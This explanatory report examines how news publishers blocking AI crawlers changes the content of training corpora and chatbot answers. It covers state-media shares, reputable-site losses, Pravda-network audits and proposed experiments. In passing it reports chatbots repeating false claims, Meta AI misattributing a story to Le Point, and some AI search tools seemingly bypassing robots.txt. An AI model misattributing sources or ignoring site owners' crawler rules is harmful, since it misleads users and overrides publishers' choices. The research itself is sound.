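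The ninefold shift therefore does not generalize to news as a whole, where text is spread over many more publishers. It does show that counting sites can badly underestimate how much text an opt-out removes. The change could also reverse quickly, since one or two broadcasters could restore much of the independent share by allowing CCBot again.

### What "controlled" covers

State media and misinformation overlap, but they are different categories. Li and colleagues call an outlet "controlled" based on who has power over it, without judging whether its reporting is true. The group includes both Russia's RT and Al Jazeera, which belongs to Qatar's state-backed network. Much of what controlled outlets publish isn't political. The paper's sample articles include one from a South African site about a new album by the Afrobeats star Davido and one from a Qatari newspaper about English football.

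The largest share of controlled pages in English comes from the United States. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so about 9.2 million pages from the agency's outlets, going back to 2013, count as controlled. That is a fifth of all controlled pages in English, and more than Russia's 8.3 million.

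With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state-media pages rises from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. The upward trend remains, but outlets labeled independent supply 18% of the pages at the end instead of 7%. The older labels are the better choice here for a reader who considers Voice of America a reliable source.

The shares also describe a very small part of the corpus. All state media together made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages. Controlled state media alone rose from about 0.14% in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025, so the training data for a model built on the latest crawl would include only slightly more of it than the data for one built on the first. The larger change would be the loss of pages from public broadcasters. Li and colleagues note that a share of news pages would be more informative than a share of all pages, but they don't calculate one.

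State media supply a far larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of the state-media pages in each language come from government-controlled outlets. State media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, but all of those come from independent broadcasters. These figures combine the whole period, so they don't show whether opt-outs have changed the mix in any of these languages.

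### Outlets rated for accuracy

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti came closer to measuring the effect on reputable news. They searched FineWeb for outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) and compared the first crawl of 2020 with one from 2025. Outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025, a fall of about 41% when calculated from the unrounded shares.

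That is close to what the blocking rates predict. If 48% of equally sized reputable sites block crawlers, the group's text should shrink by 48%, or slightly less if some sites block only partially. But the match could be a coincidence, because a group's share of a corpus can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. State media's share of English pages fell from 0.6% in early 2017 to between 0.2% and 0.3% in 2019, when hardly any sites restricted CCBot. Comparing two dates five years apart can't separate an effect of opt-outs from such drift.

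The researchers also don't report how much text came from outlets with low factual reporting. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the odds of misinformation rose, or by how much.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a rise in hyperpartisan text, but its size is unclear. Among the websites they classified by the politics of the people who share them, hyperpartisan sites' share of tokens rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, a relative increase of 12%. In their discussion, however, they give increases of 54.6% for hyperpartisan sites on the left and 43.5% for those on the right, comparing the years before 2023 with the years after. The different periods might explain part of the discrepancy, but hardly all of it. They present the 12% rise "without inferring causation", and the other figures should be read with the same caution.

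### How much text belongs to sites that have closed

Other researchers have measured how much of an existing corpus comes from sites that now restrict AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre and colleagues of the Data Provenance Initiative, was the first study to do this. It audited 14,000 domains behind the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to Chowdhury, restrictions covered almost none of the tokens in the three corpora in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. They covered more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

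These are shares of text that the corpora already contained. The audit showed how much a developer would lose by applying the new rules to old pages, and the Apertus team later did this, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in their technical report on the model, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They ranked domains by how much text each supplied to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, took the top million English and the top million non-English ones, and fetched their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked pages from every crawl since 2013. They kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file they couldn't get.

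| Source | Rules read in | Corpus | Share of tokens behind the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma | more than 5% |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | January 2025 | English data for Apertus | about 8% |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | January 2025 | Multilingual data for Apertus | about 4% |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | FineWeb-Edu | 8% |
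| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August 2025 | FineWeb-Edu, pages collected before 2024 | more than 20% |

The last figure is surprising, especially since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only rules against Common Crawl, while Fan and colleagues counted rules against any of a list of AI crawlers. One likely reason is that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages only from the million most visited websites, and popular sites restrict crawlers more often. They also read the rules seven months later. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 12 points, so it is uncertain how much data a developer would lose today.

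Fan and colleagues list the 20 domains that lost the most documents, most of which cover news, science and technology, or health. But removing a publisher's domain doesn't remove all of its text. Before the filtering, 0.354% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. Afterwards, 0.267% still did. The researchers looked through the remaining matches and found that many were Times articles that other sites had republished.

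None of these studies sorted the removed text by accuracy, but this would be easy to do for Apertus because the team has published its data preparation scripts. A researcher could count the pages from reputable and misinformation sites before and after the filter to see how the mix changes when a developer honours opt-outs as fully as it can.

### What the EU's training-data summaries add

Open corpora can't show what is in companies' private training data, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template has a section on data that the provider crawled or scraped.

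Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, for the models Apertus, SmolLM3, Bielik and Bria, and a similar document from Microsoft for Phi-4. These five documents reveal little about which news outlets a company's own crawler collects. Apertus and SmolLM3 draw on public datasets that anyone can inspect, Bria uses only licensed data, and Microsoft's document scored zero for its section on crawled data.

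The EU could begin enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026, and OpenAI started to comply just before then. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists other models from Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI for which the lab couldn't find the required summary.

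California has had a similar law since January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), a commentary from late October, calls early compliance with the two laws "broad and vague" at best. Orr's example is OpenAI's statement for California, which lists kinds of data, such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included.

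A summary would be useful for studying the access gap only if it listed the sites that supplied the most text, preferably with the amount from each. Nobody seems to have compared a large developer's summary with ratings of news sites. Even a good list of the biggest domains would reveal more about newspapers than about misinformation, because most misinformation sites are too small to appear on it.

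### The missing test

Nobody has followed individual rated sites to check whether their pages disappear from a corpus when their crawler rules change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti use ratings, crawler rules and a corpus, but they compare totals for whole groups of sites. Li and colleagues track page counts from crawl to crawl, but only for state media and without considering crawler rules. The missing test would combine the first study's ratings and rules with the second's crawl-by-crawl counts.

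The list of sites to look for should come from ratings, not from the corpus itself, because sites that block CCBot tend to drop out of Common Crawl. Lawenda found that, in a sample of Slovak websites, 2.9% of the sites that appeared in Common Crawl's lists had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.8% of those that didn't appear. Opt-outs that didn't block CCBot were about equally common in both groups, which suggests that blocking CCBot causes the difference.

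Using MBFC's ratings would allow a direct comparison with the blocking rates from 2025. Another option is Lin and colleagues' combined scores, which cover 11,520 news domains. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) divides these domains into unreliable (below 0.33), questionable, and reliable (above 0.66), so it includes the middle group that most studies leave out. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two open lists into 2,672 low-credibility domains. These could expand the misinformation group, but a researcher would need to remove the satire and merely biased sites that come from one of the lists.

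Common Crawl's archive has the advantage of containing the robots.txt files that its own crawler received, but it doesn't have every site in every crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found valid files for an average of 409,000 of the million most visited sites. The HTTP Archive, which Zhao and Berman used to study publishers' traffic, could fill some of the gaps.

For each site and each crawl, the researcher would count the pages in Common Crawl to see what the crawler collected, and the pages in FineWeb to see what survived filtering.

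**The comparison.** A site's pages may decline for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison isn't enough. Zhao and Berman's comparison of publishers that had blocked AI crawlers with those that hadn't yet would work here too. For page counts, the model could be

$$\log E[\text{pages}_{it}] = a_i + b_t + \beta \cdot \text{closed}_{it}$$

Here *i* is a site and *t* is a crawl. The term *a* accounts for the site's usual size, and *b* for anything that affects all sites in the same crawl, such as a smaller crawl or a change in FineWeb's filters. The variable "closed" is 1 if the site's robots.txt file blocked CCBot at the time of the crawl and 0 otherwise. The share of pages that remains after a site blocks CCBot is *e* to the power of β. If β were −3, about 5% of the pages would remain.

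Two checks would show whether the rule causes the loss of pages. First, before a site adds the rule, its page count should follow the same trend as other sites'. Second, sites whose rules exclude GPTBot but not CCBot should lose no pages. If they do, something else is causing the loss, such as a firewall the owner installed at the same time.

The model also estimates how many pages each closed site would have had without its rule. Adding these estimates up separately for reputable and misinformation sites gives the mix of pages FineWeb would have had if no site had opted out. Dividing the actual odds of misinformation by the odds in that hypothetical corpus gives a measured multiplier, which could replace the estimate of roughly two. Because the calculation counts pages instead of sites, it would give large publishers their proper weight.

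Only about 15 sites on the MBFC misinformation list disallowed CCBot in May 2025, so the estimate of how disallowing it affects that group would be imprecise. That imprecision would hardly affect the multiplier, which depends almost entirely on the reputable sites. Shared ownership is a more serious problem, so the margin of error should again be calculated by counting sites with the same owner as one decision.

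The test would still describe only Common Crawl and the corpora built from it. AI companies could run the same calculation on the pages that GPTBot or ClaudeBot has collected and publish the multiplier without revealing which sites are in their data.

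## Whether the changed mix shows up in chatbot answers

A change in a corpus matters to users only if it changes the answers they get. A model can pick up claims and attitudes from its training data, and a chatbot with web access can also take them from pages it fetches while answering. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot today affects only future models, but one that blocks a retrieval crawler can disappear from answers within days. Tests of commercial chatbots usually measure both effects together, because users can't tell from a single answer how much of it came from training.

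### State-media text in training data

The best evidence that the mix of training text affects answers comes from research on state media. The Chinese state had scripted or selected some of the text in an open corpus, and *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced that text through to the answers of commercial chatbots.

The researchers compared about 730,000 Chinese articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. Some of the articles were newspaper stories based on government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders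 or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking or removing the state's own outlets would leave most of this text in the corpus. A count of open and closed news outlets would not include the sites that hosted the other 88%.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers used Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained copies further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news from the same dates and topics, or on general Chinese web pages. Each copy then answered 144 political questions in Chinese, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

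After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents shifted answers in the same direction, but less. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country and not an autocracy, while the copy trained on general web pages still answered that it was autocratic.

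The 80% figure measures how often the answers moved, not how far. The experiment also probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary crawl, because the model was trained on the articles last, with no other text mixed in. Waight and colleagues point out that models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last, and they present the result as a plausible mechanism rather than a reproduction of how companies train models.

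They then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. In countries with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ in other ways. For example, people there may avoid criticising the government online even when no official has scripted anything. But the pattern didn't appear for questions about the United States and China in the same languages,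 so these languages don't simply make models more favourable to every government.

Most of those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the main tests on current models and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Newer models also complete distinctive state-media phrases more often than older ones. Larger models memorise more text in general, so the increase doesn't show that their training data contain more state media.

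None of this shows an effect of AI opt-outs. The newest collection in CulturaX dates from January 2023, seven months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so the Chinese text predates most publishers' AI rules. Waight and colleagues suggest that state outlets gain influence by staying free to read while independent newspapers close or sue. The growing share of government-controlled outlets among state media in FineWeb is consistent with this, but nobody has tested whether that growth changed any model's answers.

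### Training without the sites that opted out

Fan and colleagues came closer to testing opt-outs themselves. They define a "data compliance gap" as the performance difference between a model trained on a full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained without the sites that have opted out. They trained both kinds from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, along with a third model that excluded both the opted-out sites and the 1,158 news publishers on their list.

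| Correct answers | All pages | Without opted-out sites | Also without the news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general-knowledge tests | 42.5% | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| 1,000 questions about New York Times articles | 28.9% | 27.5% | 27.3% |

The gap in general knowledge is effectively zero. The 1.4-point gap on the New York Times questions is in the expected direction, but with 1,000 questions it could easily be chance.

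In the result most relevant to misinformation, models trained without any of the listed news publishers did no worse on political claims taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts.

The gap was larger in some subjects. Models trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on deliberately altered facts. The researchers suggest that newspaper articles help models resist such alterations. But the opted-out sites also included science and health publishers, so it isn't clear that the missing newspapers caused the difference.

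Medicine showed the most consistent gap. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens with or without opted-out medical pages. Adding those pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding opted-out news pages in the same way didn't help with questions based on Reuters articles (65.1% without them, 64.6% with them).

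These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. A small model stores fewer facts, so it may fail a question about a news story even if it was trained on the article. This would hide a gap that a larger model might show, and the researchers leave open how the gap changes with size. FineWeb-Edu, which focuses on educational text, also probably contained little misinformation, so the experiment tests the loss of good sources much better than it tests a rising share of bad ones.

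The two sets of results are compatible because Waight and colleagues added a concentrated dose of one viewpoint on one subject, while Fan and colleagues removed a small part of the text on almost every subject. A model can still learn a widely reported fact when some of the sites that report it are missing. It is presumably more vulnerable on subjects that few independent sources cover.

### Chatbots that can search the web

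A chatbot with web access doesn't have to rely on its training data for recent events. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots, all with web access, for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They chose 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true.

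All six chatbots rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Across all the questions, they debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI fell short when it attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

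NPR also put the questions to four search engines. For this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the claim at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, although Google's, unlike Bing's, debunked most of the claims.

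The test was lenient towards search engines, since one sound link was enough to pass even if a reader might click on a bad one, so the chatbots' better result is fairly convincing for these questions. The three-quarters figure is less precise than 180 answers would suggest, because the answers cover only 15 claims, all in English. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of every claim, and chatbots may do worse with falsehoods that nobody has investigated. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions in normal use.

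By July 2026, many leading news sites had been restricting AI crawlers for well over two years. The chatbots evidently still found enough accurate reporting to answer most of these questions. They might have done better with access to more of it, but the test didn't measure that.

### NewsGuard's explanation for chatbot errors

NewsGuard's later audits don't give much support to its 2024 argument that blocking helps explain why chatbots spread false claims.

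According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, NewsGuard found false information in 35% of answers from ten chatbots in 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. But the share of reputable sites that disallowed GPTBot hardly changed between May 2024 and May 2025. NewsGuard attributed the increase in false answers to chatbots no longer declining to answer and to their newly added web search, which sometimes led them to unreliable sites.

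The first change makes the increase look larger than it was. If the chatbots had declined 30% of the questions in 2024, for example, the 18% with false information would have been about 26% of the answers they gave, and the rise to 35% would be much less than a doubling.

The 35% can't be compared directly with NPR's result either. The 2025 audit covered more chatbots and more subjects, and it included a third type of question designed to get around the models' safeguards. The two figures therefore don't show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, or that blocking had stopped mattering.

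### Where reliable sources are scarce

The number of accurate articles rebutting a false claim ranges from almost none to dozens. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

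The best-known test of this involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and social media posts in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant to get Russian claims into AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers.

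Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller problem in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review later that year. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references mostly appeared in answers about narrow topics with little mainstream coverage, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation.

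The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard started from claims the network was known to have spread and included questions designed to draw out false answers. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of what ordinary users encounter. Neither audit separated what the models had learned in training from what they found through search.

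Blocking would probably also do the most harm when few reputable outlets have covered a claim. Suppose that half of all reputable outlets independently close their sites to a chatbot's retrieval crawler. If ten outlets have debunked a claim, the chance that all ten are closed is about one in 1,000. With three outlets it is one in eight, and with a single outlet it is one in two. Outlets with the same owner tend to make the same choice, which raises these chances, while copies on other sites lower them. Losing access to one national newspaper may make no difference to an answer about a major war, but a local paper may be the only reliable source on a rumour about its town.

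Web access can also help where sources are scarce. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunks that existed only in Turkish. An English speaker using a search engine would probably have missed them.

### What replaces a publisher that blocks retrieval

Many publishers restrict retrieval as well as training. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* reports that 71% of 100 top news sites block at least one retrieval crawler.

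*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) combined Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 8,082 news and media sites with archived robots.txt files and monthly estimates of the visits that chatbots sent to each site. It left out crawlers that only collect training data, such as GPTBot. By December 2025, 2,613 sites had blocked ChatGPT's access at some point, and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's. Outlets with high or very high factual ratings made up 55% of the sample but at least 85% of the sites blocking each chatbot. As a result, the average factual quality of the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity fell.

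The quality of the news sites that chatbots directed people to declined much less. The outlets Perplexity referred people to became only slightly less factual over time, and in 2025 all five chatbots in the study sent people to more factual outlets, on average, than ordinary search did. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the visits a blocking outlet lost went mostly to other large outlets and, to a lesser extent, to others with good factual ratings. When low-rated outlets blocked Perplexity, the remaining low-rated outlets lost visits. This evidence suggests that other established publishers, rather than misinformation sites, usually gain the visits that blocking outlets lose.

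As more large outlets blocked Perplexity, the measure of blocking behind that estimate rose for all the remaining large outlets at once, in years when Perplexity was growing. If large sites gained visits faster for some other reason, the estimate would look much the same. The researchers shuffled the ratings and sizes of sites at random as a check, but that doesn't rule this out.

The paper's estimate of how blocking affects the outlet itself is more solid. After an outlet blocked Perplexity's crawler, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46% to 48% compared with other sites, with no sign of a decline beforehand. But about half of the visits continued, so blocking doesn't remove a publisher from the answers.

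Citation counts suggest the same. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* reports that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations in a dataset from the marketing firm BuzzStream came from sites that block its retrieval crawlers. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* gives the example of cnbc.com, which blocked all three of OpenAI's crawlers and was still cited 1,298 times. A citation doesn't prove that the chatbot read the page, since it may have had only a headline or summary from a search index.

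Chatbots may also find the same article elsewhere. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested eight AI search tools with articles from 20 publishers. The tools cited syndicated and copied versions, and several seemed to bypass robots.txt. If a copy is accurate, the user still gets the right facts, but the publisher loses the visit.

*Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions* (Michelson, November 2026) describes a study of 44 news sites and their visibility in eight AI engines. Michelson argues that blocking can affect which sources the engines use when a publisher's journalism is missing, and that the rules don't always work as publishers expect. The second point agrees with the citation counts. But Michelson founded and runs Five Blocks, the firm that carried out the study. It advises clients on how they appear online,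 so it has a commercial interest in publishers worrying about their visibility. A sample of 44 sites also can't show what happens to thousands of smaller outlets, and the study measured visibility, not whether the answers became less accurate.

Better sources don't guarantee better answers, because a chatbot can cite a good newspaper and still misreport it. Of the five chatbots that Zhou and colleagues compared, Perplexity sent people to the most factual outlets. Yet in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, which used different questions, it gave false information in 47% of its answers, the second-highest rate reported. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

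### Changing access and nothing else

None of these studies changes only publishers' access rules and then measures the accuracy of answers about news. Fan and colleagues come closest to doing this for training, but they didn't test whether the models repeated current misinformation. The audits of commercial chatbots can't separate the effect of access from those of training methods, search ranking or a company's policy on declining questions.

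The effect on retrieval could be tested with fairly few resources. A researcher could ask one model the same questions using two search indexes, one with every page and one without the pages that publishers close to the model's crawler. The questions should include obscure claims as well as famous ones, because the arithmetic above suggests that any harm would be concentrated in the obscure ones. A third run without web access would show how the model answers from its training alone.

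The training experiment would cost more because it would need two larger models. One would be trained on a full corpus and the other on a corpus without the sites that had opted out. Both corpora would include the misinformation sites. If the second model repeated more false claims than the first without web access, the access gap would be the likely cause.
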